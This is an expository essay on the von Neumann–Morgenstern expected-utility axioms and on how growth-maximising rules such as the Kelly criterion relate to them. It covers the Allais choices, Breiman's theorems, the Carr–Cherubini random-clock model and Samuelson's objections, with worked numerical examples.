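# The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and rival decision rules: where maximising growth departs from expected utility

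## What do the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms say, and what follows from them?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and decision theory, of how a rational agent chooses among options with uncertain results. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and values an option by the average of these utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli proposed ranking gambles this way in 1738. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started instead with an agent's preferences between gambles, without assuming utilities. They asked what conditions those preferences must meet for the agent to count as maximising average utility. These conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Leonard Savage extended this preference-based version in 1954 to cases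 without given probabilities. According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, it became the dominant economic model of individual choice.

Several other rules for ranking gambles compete with expected utility. The Kelly rule sizes each bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible over many rounds. Risk-sensitive rules rank a gamble lower for its spread or its worst cases, and lexicographic rules compare options on one criterion and use a second only to break ties. Any rule that satisfies the axioms is equivalent to maximising the expected value of some utility function. A rule that isn't equivalent either violates an axiom or ranks something other than the gambles the axioms cover, and it takes some care to tell which.

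### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A pension plan or a surgical operation counts as a lottery if the agent knows the chances, and a sure outcome is a lottery that gives one outcome with probability 1. Given two lotteries A and C and a number p between 0 and 1, the probability mixture pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A is 100 for sure and C is a coin toss between 100 and nothing, their half-and-half mixture is a 75% chance of 100 and a 25% chance of nothing. The axioms apply to a set of lotteries that contains every mixture of its members, including many that nobody will ever be offered.

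A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B", A ≻ B means "A is better than B", and A ~ B means "A and B are equally good".

Completeness requires that any two lotteries can be compared: A ≽ B, or B ≽ A, or both. Someone violates it if, asked to rank curing cancer against eradicating poverty, they neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good. If adding a small bonus to one side does not settle the matter, that is a sign of a gap in their preferences rather than indifference. According to the philosopher Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Itzhak Gilboa finds the axiom compelling because a choice has to be made anyway. Robert Aumann objected in 1962 that many of the comparisons involve situations the agent will never face, and doubted that rationality demands an answer to all of them. The theory can be adapted to do without completeness: Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed in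 2004 how to represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, with A ≽ B only when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every function in the set (Denti 2015, *Expected Utility*, lecture notes for an MIT course).

Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Hardly anyone rejects this in the abstract, but Denti gives an example of how easily it fails. Suppose an agent is indifferent between any two sums of money that differ by a cent or less. Applied repeatedly, transitivity implies that the agent is also indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars. If the agent prefers the billion, its preferences are intransitive. The usual defence of the axiom is the money pump, a series of offers through which an agent with intransitive preferences knowingly pays for what it could have kept for free.

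Continuity requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some p strictly between 0 and 1 makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Let A be a gain of £10, B no change, and C death. Someone who would refuse every gamble between the £10 and death, however small the chance of death, violates continuity. Stefánsson replies that the same person would presumably cross a street to pick up a dropped £10 note, which is a gamble of this kind. That is a good point about how people behave, but it does not show that someone who refused to cross on principle would be making a mistake.

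Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred. For every A, B and C, and every p strictly between 0 and 1,

A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

A parent with one concert ticket and two children might violate the independence axiom. The parent is indifferent between giving the ticket to the daughter (A) and giving it to the son (B), but would rather toss a coin than do either. Since A ~ B, independence requires the parent to be indifferent between the two mixtures formed by combining A and B each with B, half and half. The first mixture is the coin toss, ½A + ½B, and the second is ½B + ½B, which is just B, so the axiom rules out preferring the toss.

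The main argument for independence is that the prizes of a lottery, unlike ordinary goods, can't be had together. Left shoes become more valuable as their owner gets more right shoes, but whoever gets prize A does not get prize C, so C cannot make A more or less attractive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a version of this argument, and Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace how it later persuaded Paul Samuelson. The argument is strong as long as everything the agent cares about is part of an individual prize. The parent, however, cares that each child had a chance, which is a feature of the whole lottery.

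### The theorem and why it holds

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome x a number u(x), such that

A ≽ B exactly when Σ A(x)u(x) ≥ Σ B(x)u(x),

where A(x) is the probability of x under lottery A and the sums run over all outcomes. One direction is routine. Any two averages can be compared, "at least as large as" is transitive, averages move smoothly with the probabilities, and a component that two lotteries share cancels from both sides. The other direction, from axioms to numbers, is the remarkable one, and the proof in Denti's notes constructs u explicitly.

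Let b be a best outcome and w a worst outcome, with b ≻ w. (If no outcome is better than any other, a constant u will do.) The first step is to show that, among gambles that yield either b or w, a higher chance of b is always better. This follows from independence, which implies that mixing b with w gives something better than w. Suppose one gamble has chance α of b and another has a smaller chance β. Replacing the first gamble with w, with probability 1 − β/α, produces the second. Since the first gamble is better than w, independence implies that the second is worse than the first.

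For any outcome x between b and w, continuity implies that there is some chance of b at which the gamble is exactly as good as getting x for sure. By the first step, there is only one such chance. We call it the indifference probability of x and use it as the utility u(x), so the best outcome b has utility 1 and the worst outcome w has utility 0.

The last step extends the argument to general lotteries. Suppose a lottery gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Each xᵢ is as good as a gamble that gives b with probability u(xᵢ) and w otherwise. Independence implies that the agent stays indifferent as each outcome is replaced with its matching gamble. The only prizes left are then b and w, and the total probability of b is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, which is the lottery's expected utility. A higher probability of b is better, so the lottery with the higher expected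 utility is better. The proof relies mainly on independence, which justifies both the first step and this one.

Together with the axioms, an agent's answer about one gamble can determine its choice between two others. Suppose the worst outcome is nothing, the best is 100, and the agent finds 50 for sure exactly as good as a 70% chance of 100. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, then u(50) = 0.7. Now suppose the agent must choose between an 80% chance of 50 and a 55% chance of 100. Since 50 is as good as a 70% chance of 100, an 80% chance of 50 is as good as a 56% chance of 100 (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). The agent should therefore take the 80% chance of 50, although its average payout is only 40, against 55 for the other gamble.

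### What the utility numbers measure

Setting the ends of the scale at 0 and 1 was a convenience. Replacing u with 10 + 20u gives the three outcomes utilities of 10, 24 and 30. The two gambles then score 21.2 and 21, so their order is unchanged. Only functions of the form a + bu, with b positive, preserve the order of all gambles. Squaring the utilities, for instance, keeps the outcomes in order but cuts u(50) to 0.49, so the 80% chance of 50 drops to 0.392 and ranks below the other gamble. The zero point and the unit therefore carry no information, and neither does a comparison of one person's utility level with another's. Ratios of differences are informative because they are the same on every permissible scale. For example, the step from nothing to 50 is always 7/3 the size of the step from 50 to 100.

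In the example, 50 is halfway from 0 to 100 in money but seven tenths of the way in utility. Each further unit of money adds less utility, so u is concave. An agent with a concave utility function is risk-averse, meaning it prefers 50 for sure to an even chance of 100 or nothing. The 0.7 came from a question about gambles, not satisfaction, so the concavity doesn't mean that the agent enjoys the first 50 more than the second. Stefánsson describes two people who both insist that every extra pound means as much to them as the last. One accepts an even bet to win or lose £100, and the other refuses because they dislike gambling. The theory has to assign them differently shaped utility functions, because only the shape of u can represent a difference in attitude to risk.

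Some economists have answered that utility is only a way of representing choices. Critics reply that an adviser who recommends a gamble because it has the higher expected utility must mean by utility something that exists before the choice. The dispute matters a good deal for what expected utility explains, but much less for whether a given rule satisfies the axioms, since that requires only that some u reproduce the rule's rankings. For example, a rule that ranks gambles by the average logarithm of wealth satisfies the axioms even if nobody's pleasure in money is logarithmic.

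Because expected utility applies a single curve to every stake, an agent's choices about small bets constrain its choices about large ones. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser turns down an even bet to win $105 or lose $100 at every level of wealth, it must also turn down an even bet to lose $2,000 or win any sum, however large. Refusing the small bet at every level of wealth means that the value of an extra dollar shrinks by a steady fraction as wealth rises, until vast gains add almost nothing. Rabin's conclusion does not apply to an agent whose u is the logarithm of wealth, because that agent accepts the $105 bet once it has more than $2,100.

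### The Allais choices

The best-known case against independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who presented examples like the following at a colloquium in Paris in 1952. The first choice is between a sure 1 million and a lottery with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million, each paying nothing otherwise. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 5 million in the second.

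It helps to imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First choice, risky | 1 million | 5 million | nothing |
| Second choice, safe | nothing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Second choice, risky | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

In each choice, the first 89 tickets pay the same under both options, so only the other eleven matter. In both choices, one option pays a million on all eleven, and the other pays 5 million on ten and nothing on one. Let A be a million for sure and B a 10/11 chance of 5 million. The first choice is between an 11% chance of A and an 11% chance of B, with a million otherwise. The second is the same, but with nothing otherwise. The axiom therefore requires an agent who prefers A to B to take the safer option in both choices, and one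 who prefers B to take the riskier option in both.

Comparing expected utilities gives the same result. Preferring the sure million means 0.11u(1m) is greater than 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0). Preferring the risky option in the second choice means 0.11u(1m) is smaller than that sum. No function u can satisfy both inequalities, whatever its curvature, so stronger risk aversion in the ordinary sense cannot explain the pattern.

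People have long disagreed about what to conclude from the usual answers. Savage gave them himself, then decided on reflection that he had made a mistake and changed them. Others propose to describe the outcomes more fully. In the first choice, winning nothing on ticket 100 becomes "nothing, after passing up a sure million", which is worse than plain nothing. Once the description includes this disappointment, the eleven tickets are no longer the same in both choices. This saves the independence axiom, but if any feeling about a gamble may go into the description of its prizes, hardly any behaviour could ever count against the axiom. Others accept the usual answers as rational and change the theory, for example to a rank-dependent one, where the weight on an outcome depends on how it ranks among the lottery's other outcomes. Stefánsson judges that most economists now reject expected utility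 as a description of how people choose but keep it as a standard for how they should.

### How independence entered the theory

The central axiom, independence, is not in von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list. Fishburn and Wakker explain that it is implicit in the objects to which the axioms apply. In modern versions, the agent ranks and mixes lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead mixed what they called utilities, which are best understood as indifference classes, each containing all the lotteries an agent finds equally good. The mixture of two classes is well defined only if it does not matter which lottery is taken from each, and this is what independence requires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the step to adding masses, where swapping an object for another of the same mass leaves the total unchanged. Experiment confirms this for masses, but Allais challenged the corresponding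 assumption for preferences.

The mathematics of the 1944 book was correct, but it left the most disputable assumption, independence, implicit. Norman Dalkey noticed this in a 1949 working paper that few people read. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of independence in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, and in 1952 Edmond Malinvaud explained how the original theory had contained it. Samuelson was at first a severe critic, according to Moscati (2016) in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*. In letters they exchanged in 1950, Samuelson convinced Savage that the theorem needs independence in full strength, and Savage convinced him that the axiom was reasonable.

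In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor simplified the theory further. Their theorem applies to any mixture space, a set of objects with a mixing operation that satisfies three rules. Mixing x and y in the proportion 1 to 0 gives x. A mixture of λ parts x and 1 − λ parts y is the same as one of 1 − λ parts y and λ parts x. Adding more y to such a mixture, so that the original mixture makes up a share μ of the total, gives a mixture with λμ parts x. As Qin and Shubik (2015) restate the theorem, the utility function and its uniqueness follow from a complete and transitive ranking, a form of continuity, and independence for half-and-half mixtures of equally good objects. The parent with the concert ticket violates even this weak form of independence.

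The mixing rules are so general that they can fail for physical mixtures. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, relays an example in which two different gasolines, both with an octane number of 100, blend into one with an octane number of 105. Mixing two things with the same value therefore does not always preserve that value. This cannot happen with probabilities, but it can happen with other quantities that people combine, so a decision rule that ranks gambles by such a quantity needs checking against each axiom.

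### Assumptions outside the four axioms

The last step of the proof treated gambles inside a gamble as a single chance of b. This step assumes reduction of compound lotteries, which means that the agent judges a gamble whose prize is another gamble only by the final probabilities of outcomes. For example, winning £5,000 if a coin lands heads three times in a row is exactly as good as winning it by drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight. When a lottery is defined as a list of final probabilities, the assumption holds automatically and is easy to overlook. Stefánsson lists it as a fifth axiom. The assumption excludes any enjoyment or dread of the gambling itself, and von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that their framework could not express a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction.

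Mongin found that the theorem needs less reduction of compound gambles than people had thought. Under Herstein and Milnor's rules, a 1/4 chance of $1 and a 3/4 chance of a second gamble, itself 1/3 on $1 and 2/3 on $2, does reduce to an even chance of $1 or $2. But suppose one gamble gives a 1/4 chance of $3 and a 3/4 chance of that same second gamble, while another gives a 1/4 chance of $1 and a 3/4 chance of a gamble with 1/3 on $3 and 2/3 on $2. Both give $1, $2 and $3 with final probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, yet they remain distinct under the rules. The theorem still applies, and its utility function gives them equal value, so indifference between them follows from the theorem and need not be assumed. Mongin doubts that this difference matters much and recommends assuming full reduction.

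The axioms also take the probabilities as known, as they are in roulette but not in a football match. In practice, an estimate from good data can be enough. A patient who hears that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients can reasonably act as if the chance were 99%, even if their own chance is different.

A further assumption is that the description of each outcome includes everything the agent cares about. The dispute over disappointment in the Allais choices is about this assumption. The parent's coin toss raises the same issue if "the son gets the ticket after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "the son gets the ticket". The outcome of a monetary bet might be the payment, the bettor's total wealth afterwards, or the whole path that wealth takes over time, and a ranking that satisfies independence under one description may violate it under another.

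Finally, the theorem covers a single choice among lotteries, made before any outcome is known. By itself it does not settle what an agent should do halfway through a sequence of decisions, and it treats a series of bets as one large lottery over the final results. This can have awkward consequences, as Samuelson showed in 1963. If an expected-utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 at every level of wealth he might reach during a series of a hundred such bets, he must also refuse the whole series, although it wins $5,000 on average and has only about one chance in 2,300 of losing money.

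## When is maximising growth the same as maximising expected utility?

In Samuelson's series of bets, each win or loss is a fixed sum, so the results add up. For someone who reinvests, they multiply. If a gamble has gross return R, meaning that it multiplies the wealth staked on it by R, then an agent who starts with wealth W₀ and stakes everything n times in a row ends with

Wₙ = W₀ × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ.

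Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of rounds gives the average rate of growth:

(1/n) log(Wₙ/W₀) = (log R₁ + log R₂ + … + log Rₙ)/n.

If the rounds are independent and all have the same chances, the right-hand side is a sample average. By the law of large numbers, it converges with probability 1 to E[log R], the expected logarithm of the gross return. *Kelly Criterion* (Lototsky and Pollok, 2020) derives this for any distribution of returns with finite E|log R|. The long-run growth rate is therefore, like expected utility, the expected value of a function of the outcome.

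### A toss that gains on average and loses over time

In *Ergodicity Economics*, a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Peters starts from a fair coin toss that multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average factor is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, which is √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. This is the geometric mean of 1.5 and 0.6, and its logarithm, about −0.053, is E[log R], where R is the factor for a single round.

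Someone who starts with £100 and stakes everything for a hundred rounds has an expected final wealth of about £13,150 and a median of about 52 pence. They need at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. Over a thousand rounds, the chance of being ahead drops to roughly one in 7,000. The expected wealth stays high because a few very lucky sequences pay enormous sums.

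Holding some wealth back changes the result. If the bettor stakes a fraction f each round, heads multiplies total wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. The growth rate is then

½ log[(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f)] = ½ log(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²),

which is highest at f = 1/4. The two factors become 1.125 and 0.9, and wealth grows by about 0.62% a round in the long run. At f = 1/2 the growth rate is zero, and beyond that the bettor's wealth shrinks towards nothing. For any bet that gains a fraction b of the stake with probability p and otherwise loses a fraction a, Lototsky and Pollok give the best fraction as p/a − (1 − p)/b. Here that is 0.5/0.4 − 0.5/0.5, or 1/4 again. The formula can also exceed 1: for an even chance of gaining 50% or losing 10%, it gives 4, so the bettor would have to borrow three times their own wealth.

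Wealth is much less predictable than its growth rate. The sum of the logarithms typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to √n. Dividing by n makes this difference negligible when n is large, but the range of likely fortunes keeps widening. After a hundred rounds of staking a quarter of their wealth, the bettor has a median wealth of 1.86 times its starting value but still has a 31% chance of having lost money.

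### The expected-log rule satisfies all four axioms

Under the expected-log rule, an agent chooses the option with the highest expected logarithm of next-period wealth. If current wealth is W₀ and the gross return is R, then log(W₀R) = log W₀ + log R. Current wealth adds the same constant to every option, so the agent can rank options by expected log R without knowing W₀. A lottery A over positive gross returns has the score V(A) = Σ A(x) log x, which is its expected utility with u = log.

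Any ranking by expected utility satisfies all four axioms, so this one does too. The coin toss illustrates continuity and independence.

For the continuity axiom, let A be a sure factor of 1.5, B no change, and C a sure factor of 0.6. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C scores the same as B when p is about 0.557. If a coin had that chance of heads, staking everything would be as good as not playing, which is why the bettor above needed 56 heads in a hundred.

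The earlier fair coin example illustrates independence. Declining the toss scores 0 and staking everything scores −0.053. If each option has an even chance of being replaced by a doubling of wealth, the scores become 0.347 and 0.320, so declining is still better. The restriction to positive returns is necessary because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a chance of total ruin would conflict with continuity.

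### Geometric and other means

People often describe the Kelly rule as maximising the geometric mean of wealth. This gives the same ranking as V, because the geometric mean is the exponential of V and the exponential function preserves order. Applying any increasing function after averaging leaves the ranking unchanged. Squaring the utilities in the earlier example changed a ranking because the squaring came before the averaging.

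The geometric mean belongs to a large family. Take any continuous, strictly increasing function f, apply it to the outcomes, average the results, and convert back:

M_f(X) = f⁻¹(E[f(X)]).

This is a quasi-arithmetic mean, which Nagumo and Kolmogorov studied in 1930, according to *The Well-meaning Economist* (2019). For the coin toss, f(x) = x gives the ordinary average, 1.05, the logarithm gives the geometric mean, 0.949, and f(x) = −1/x gives the harmonic mean, about 0.857. When f is an agent's utility function for money, M_f is the sure amount that the agent finds as good as the gamble. Ranking gambles by this amount gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility.

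In *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, StrivingForLegibility (2024) proves the stronger result that, for any agent that satisfies the axioms and almost any mean in the family, there is a quantity whose mean the agent maximises. For example, someone who maximises expected money also maximises the geometric mean of e^x, where x is the amount of money. Saying that an agent maximises a geometric mean is therefore uninformative unless we also specify the quantity being averaged.

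A rule that combines arithmetic and geometric means can violate expected utility theory. Suppose the parent with the concert ticket works out each child's expected utility, counting 1 for going and 0 for staying at home, and then takes the geometric mean across the two children. Giving the ticket to either child scores √(1 × 0) = 0, while tossing a coin scores √(½ × ½) = ½. The parent is indifferent between the two children but prefers the toss, which violates independence.

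### Bernoulli, Kelly and the reason for the logarithm

In 1738 Bernoulli chose the logarithm as his utility function, reasoning that an extra coin matters less the more one already has. Ziemba and MacLean recount in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* that the logarithm explained why nobody would pay a fortune for the St. Petersburg gamble, which pays 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Its expected payout is infinite, but its geometric mean is only 2.

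John Kelly of Bell Labs also arrived at the logarithm, but from a different problem. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) imagines a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over an unreliable private wire while bets at even odds are still open. If the wire is right with probability q, staking everything each time maximises expected capital, but the gambler eventually goes broke with probability 1. Staking a fraction 2q − 1 maximises the growth rate. If the wire is right 60% of the time, that stake is 20%, and the gambler's capital grows by about 2% per bet. With logarithms to base 2, the highest growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Claude Shannon defined it.

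Kelly argued that the gambler should maximise the expected logarithm of his capital because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets", not because of how much he values money. If the gambler's wife allowed him a dollar a week and no reinvestment, he should maximise his expected winnings each week, because the winnings themselves would then add up.

People still disagree about what justifies the Kelly bet. *Why Bet Kelly?* argues that it is optimal only for an agent whose utility is logarithmic in wealth, because the axioms require maximising expected utility and the Kelly bet maximises E[log W]. *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* attributes the bet's usefulness to repetition and compounding. The axioms cannot settle this disagreement, because the ranking of bets is the same under both justifications.

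Repeated betting can even make utility close to logarithmic. In an example from *Why Bet Kelly?*, each unit of money is worth the same up to a ceiling, money beyond it is worth nothing, and the agent expects a long run of favourable bets before spending any. Working backwards from the end gives a utility for current money that is roughly logarithmic. Without the ceiling, the agent would still maximise expected utility by staking everything on every bet, however many rounds lay ahead.

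### What Breiman proved

Kelly showed that his gambler overtakes anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, but he didn't show that the gambler beats someone who varies their bets. Henry Latané independently brought the criterion to finance in 1959. In 1961, Leo Breiman proved the general results in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*. He considered independent repetitions of a game with finitely many outcomes and allowed rivals to use any strategy, including one that depends on past results.

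Breiman's result about wealth is that the ratio of a rival's fortune to the expected-log bettor's converges, with probability 1, to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. No strategy therefore has a higher long-run growth rate than maximising expected log. If the rival avoids any bet that could wipe them out, and their shortfalls in expected log add up to infinity over the rounds, the ratio falls towards zero. A rival who departs from the best bet only a few times may lag by no more than a constant factor. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends the bound on the ratio from finitely many outcomes to arbitrary random variables with expectations.

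If the rival stakes everything in the coin toss while the expected-log bettor stakes a quarter, heads multiplies the ratio of the rival's fortune to the bettor's by 1.5/1.125, or 4/3, and tails multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. The expected ratio stays at exactly 1, but the ratio's geometric mean falls by about 6% a round, so the ratio goes to zero with probability 1.

The other result concerns the expected time to reach a target fortune. It applies to favourable games in which the logarithms of the best strategy's returns are not all whole-number multiples of a single number. The coin toss qualifies, because no whole-number power of 1.125 equals one of 0.9, apart from the zeroth. As the target grows, the rival's expected time minus the expected-log bettor's approaches a limit that is never negative, and is zero only if the rival's bets are equivalent. For nearer targets the expected-log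 bettor may be slower on average, but by no more than a fixed number of rounds, whatever the target or the rival's strategy.

In *Optimal Betting*, Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025) approximate the number of rounds needed to reach a distant goal by dividing the logarithm of the required wealth multiple by the growth rate. Multiplying wealth by a million takes about 2,220 rounds when staking a quarter of it on each coin toss, and about 3,470 when staking a tenth.

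Breiman did not find the fastest strategy for a given finite goal, and the best way to reach a sum by a deadline can differ greatly from maximising growth. Someone who must double their money within two tosses has a 25% chance if they stake all of it each time and no chance if they stake a quarter, because two heads would then multiply it by only 1.27. The theorems also do not show that an agent ought to care about long-run growth, a claim Samuelson disputed for decades.

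### Three rules with one name

"Maximise growth" can refer to at least three rules. One, the expected-log rule, ranks lotteries over wealth after the next round. Another, the limit-growth rule, ranks whole wealth processes by their growth rate as time goes to infinity. These two recommend the same stake when an agent faces the same independent gamble for ever, but they can disagree about a single round. Losing 99% of one's wealth today and then growing at 0.62% a round gives the same long-run growth rate as growing at 0.62% from the start, but the expected-log rule gives today's loss a score of −4.6.

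The population-growth rule chooses the behaviour under which a population, or its total wealth, grows fastest. That choice can depend on whether chance affects members separately or all together. If a large group pools its wealth after every round and each member tosses a separate coin, heads and tails nearly cancel out within the round, and the total grows at close to the average factor. The website Ergodicity Economics presents such pooling as a solution to the puzzle of why individuals cooperate. If a single toss decides the result for everyone, pooling makes no difference.

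| Rule | What it ranks | Stake everything | Stake a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-log | Lotteries over next-round wealth | −0.053 | +0.006 |
| Limit-growth | Endless wealth processes | −5.1% a round | +0.62% a round |
| Population-growth, separate tosses | Pooled wealth of a large group | about +5% a round | about +1.25% a round |
| Population-growth, one shared toss | Pooled wealth of a large group | −5.1% a round | +0.62% a round |

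So far, only the expected-log rule has been shown to be expected utility with a logarithm. The law of large numbers links it to the limit-growth rule, but two rules can agree on the best stake even if the axioms hold for the set of objects one rule ranks and not for the set the other ranks.

### Does the Kelly rule require normally distributed returns?

Cherubini (2025), in *Betting Around the Clock*, claims that the Kelly rule maximises average growth only if the logarithms of returns are normally distributed, and that otherwise it stakes too much. Log returns in markets usually aren't normally distributed, so the claim would rule out most practical uses. It also contradicts the derivation above, which requires only that E|log R| be finite. In the coin toss, for example, log R takes just two values, so it isn't normally distributed. Lototsky and Pollok give a more extreme example, in which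 the gross return is the square of a variable with the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The average return is infinite, but E[log R] exists and the best stake is one half, at which wealth doubles per round on average in the long run.

The finiteness condition fails for a gamble that pays e to the power 2ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its expected logarithm is infinite, so there is no finite growth rate to maximise. But Cherubini's claim is about ordinary returns for which the expectation exists, so the disagreement must come from somewhere else.

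It comes from a model in Carr and Cherubini (2022), in *Generalized Compounding and Growth Optimal Portfolios*. Markets are busy at some times and quiet at others, which they represent with a random clock. In each round wealth grows at a rate s for a random time Z that averages 1, so the gross return is e^(sZ). They average this return over the possible clock times, which gives ψ(s) = E[e^(sZ)], and recover s with the inverse function ψ⁻¹. In their version of the Kelly rule, ψ⁻¹ replaces the logarithm. For a gamma-distributed clock with variance θ,

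ψ⁻¹(R) = (1 − R^(−θ))/θ,

which approaches log R as θ goes to zero. With θ = 0.5, the best stake in the coin toss drops from 25% to about 17%.

Whether a stake of 17% improves on one of 25% depends on what the factors 1.5 and 0.6 stand for. If they are what the toss actually pays, no correction for time is needed. Wealth is the product of the factors received, and by the law of large numbers it grows at 0.55% a round with a stake of 17% and 0.62% with a stake of 25%, so the correction slows growth.

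Now suppose that the factors for total wealth, 1 + 0.5f and 1 − 0.4f, are averages over the clock, so that the actual return in a round may be higher or lower. The logarithm of the actual return is sZ. If s and Z are uncorrelated, as Cherubini assumes, its expected value is E[s] × E[Z], which equals E[s], the quantity his formula maximises. Wealth then grows at 0.41% a round with a stake of 17% and at 0.31% with a stake of 25%. But a Kelly bettor who takes the expected logarithm of actual returns would also stake 17%. The 25% comes from averaging away some of the variation in returns before taking logarithms, which Kelly's derivation does not do.

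Cherubini argues that the clock adds randomness at the investor's horizon that works against the law of large numbers. Yet he also assumes that the clock times are independent and average 1, so the law applies to them too, and total clock time divided by the number of rounds converges to 1. His numbers are still useful as a warning that an investor who puts smoothed returns into the Kelly formula could overbet. In a stock market example, with clock variances that earlier studies estimated from American share indices, the recommended stake falls from 63.5% of wealth to between 37% and 46%.

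Carr and Cherubini stress that they derive their rule without using expected utility. But with the gamma clock, the rule ranks one-round gambles by the expected value of (1 − R^(−θ))/θ. For a fixed θ, this is expected utility with a power function for u that is more risk-averse than the logarithm, and it satisfies all four axioms.

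## Does growing fastest in the long run make the rule rational?

The axioms don't specify a utility function. The logarithm satisfies them, and so do the more cautious power function behind Cherubini's rule and a linear function, which suits an agent who cares only about average wealth. Supporters of the Kelly rule argue for the logarithm without appealing to anyone's attitude to risk. They say that over a long enough series of favourable bets, the Kelly bettor almost surely ends up richer than a rival who bets differently, so anyone with a long horizon should follow the rule.

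### How long is the long run?

*The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006), by Edward Thorp, the mathematician who used the rule in blackjack and later on Wall Street, bases this argument on Breiman's theorem. Thorp applies the theorem to any rival strategy that is "essentially different", meaning that its shortfall in expected log wealth grows faster than the standard deviation of the difference between the two strategies' log wealth. Any other fixed stake on the same bets qualifies, because the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds n, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n.

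A Kelly bettor can take a very long time to pull ahead. In one of Thorp's examples, a bettor wins even-money bets 51% of the time, so the Kelly stake is 2%. After 10,000 bets, the expected lead over a rival who stakes 1% is half a standard deviation, giving about a 69% chance of being ahead. The chance reaches 84% after 40,000 bets and 98% after 160,000. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise finds that the long run "can be quite long" for risky ventures, though a moderate number of plays is enough when risk is low. Over a single favourable even-money bet, the Kelly bettor will probably finish behind anyone who stakes more, because a win is more likely than a loss.

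### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson's objection would apply even if investors lived for a million rounds. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson explains that a colleague prompted the theorem by declining a single coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague was willing to take a hundred such tosses, because the law of large numbers would make a profit almost certain.

The theorem rules out this pair of answers for an agent that would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth within reach. Whatever happens in the first ninety-nine tosses, the agent would refuse the last, so it prefers ninety-nine tosses to a hundred. By the same reasoning it prefers ninety-eight to ninety-nine, and so on down to none. Playing a hundred tosses makes a loss less likely, but it also raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000, and expected utility depends on both. The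 colleague should have asked for a hundred tosses at a hundredth of the size, which would have divided the risk instead of adding to it.

The theorem refutes a popular argument for the Kelly rule, that risks cancel out if one keeps betting, but it doesn't count against the rule itself. An agent with logarithmic utility accepts the single toss once it has more than $200, so it never meets the theorem's condition.

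In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), Samuelson disputes the inference that, because final wealth is a product of many factors, maximising the geometric mean in every round must come close to maximising the expected utility of final wealth, whatever the utility function. In the gamble he used, as set out by the finance-teaching site Fight Finance, the investor must put everything into one of three options in every round. The first pays $2.70 or $0.30 per dollar, with equal chances. The second pays $1.44 or $0.81, and the third is cash.

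| Option | Mean factor | Geometric mean | Expected wealth after 100 rounds, from $1 | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.70 or 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.9 | about $400 quadrillion | $0.00003 |
| 1.44 or 0.81 | 1.125 | 1.08 | about $130,000 | about $2,200 |
| Cash | 1 | 1 | $1 | $1 |

Under the first option, expected wealth grows rapidly but ruin becomes nearly certain. The chance of being ahead is 18% after a hundred rounds and about 0.13% after a thousand. An agent with linear utility picks this option, while one with logarithmic utility picks the second.

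An agent whose utility is the square root of wealth is risk-averse, unlike one with linear utility, but it also picks the first option. It values one round of that option as much as having its wealth multiplied by 1.2 for certain, against about 1.10 for the second. It values a hundred rounds of the first option as much as a sure $83 million. All three agents satisfy all four axioms. Many people think it foolish to risk ruin this way, but that is a criticism of the agent's utility function, and it doesn't follow from the axioms.

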